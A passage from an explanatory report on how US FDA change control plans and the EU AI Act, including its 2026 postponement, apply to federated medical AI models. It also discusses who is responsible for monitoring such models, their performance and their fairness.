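In the United States, a manufacturer can include a release test in a predetermined change control plan. The current FDA guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), explains what a plan must contain, how the agency reviews it, and which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Rotalinti and colleagues note that plans include ways to validate each change and to reverse updates that worsen performance. The FDA also asks manufacturers to state whether updates will be automatic and whether every site will receive the same one, which matters for personalised federated models.

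A change control plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes to the model, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will notice when patients or care change. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift, but such a request doesn't require manufacturers to do anything. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

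The main requirements of the European Union's AI Act do not yet apply to medical devices, and an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most medical AI is high-risk under the Act because an independent body has to assess it before sale.

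Several of the postponed requirements deal directly with models that keep learning. Article 15 of the Act requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence a system's future inputs. Article 72 requires providers, usually the companies that sell the systems, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Under Article 43, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, which allows something like the American change control plan.

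The amended Act also has a new Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. One condition, set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective for this purpose. For a federation, this seems to favour sharing group totals. If totals are enough to find a gap, a provider will struggle to argue that it needs each patient's ethnicity. The hospitals would still have to process each patient's ethnicity to calculate the totals.

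The rules for medical devices could change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the device laws to another part of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* says the Act would then apply to AI devices only to a limited extent. The July 2026 amendment left the device laws where they were, and Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess devices, confirms that the Act's requirements still apply directly. The amendment also clarifies the scope of a grace period for systems sold before the deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Some older models may therefore be exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly.

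European device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, but none of that law, the AI Act or the FDA's guidance sets a maximum fairness gap. A manufacturer that monitors its product thoroughly may still have to decide for itself whether a 10-point gap is acceptable. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (Rebocho, Marques and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 documents and concluded that developers still lack guidance on how to build fairness into AI systems under the Act and manage the trade-offs.

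### Who is responsible for a federated model

Regulators place the main responsibility for monitoring on the manufacturer. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that regulators generally check that the manufacturer has a suitable system and don't monitor models continuously themselves. This arrangement works most easily when one company trains the model, controls its updates and receives reports of its failures.

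In a federation, these roles can belong to different parties. A company may run the server and sell the model, but only the hospitals can examine the training records and find out what happened to the patients. If the company is legally responsible, it depends on the hospitals for the evidence to meet its duties. If a group of hospitals develops the model for its own use, there may be no outside company, and each hospital could assume that another is checking the model.

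Personalised models make responsibility harder to assign. Under the AI Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties. A hospital that retrains the shared model on its own patients' data might therefore become responsible for its version, unless the original provider had planned for such changes. A small hospital may not have enough staff or cases to test its version properly.

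A sensible arrangement would name one organisation as the manufacturer before training starts and give it the final decision on releases. The hospitals would agree by contract to report counts for each patient group by a fixed date, reserve some patients' data for testing, and store their own updates and logs. They would also have to examine their records for bias on the manufacturer's behalf. A hospital that repeatedly failed to report could be excluded from the next training round, although exclusion would be a poor penalty if that hospital treated most of the patients in a minority group.

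Each hospital also needs the right to stop using a version without waiting for the others. In the three-hospital audit described earlier, the model missed half of group B's cases at the third hospital but only 30% across the federation. The third hospital would have good reason to suspend the model at once, even though the manufacturer might reasonably want more evidence before withdrawing it everywhere.
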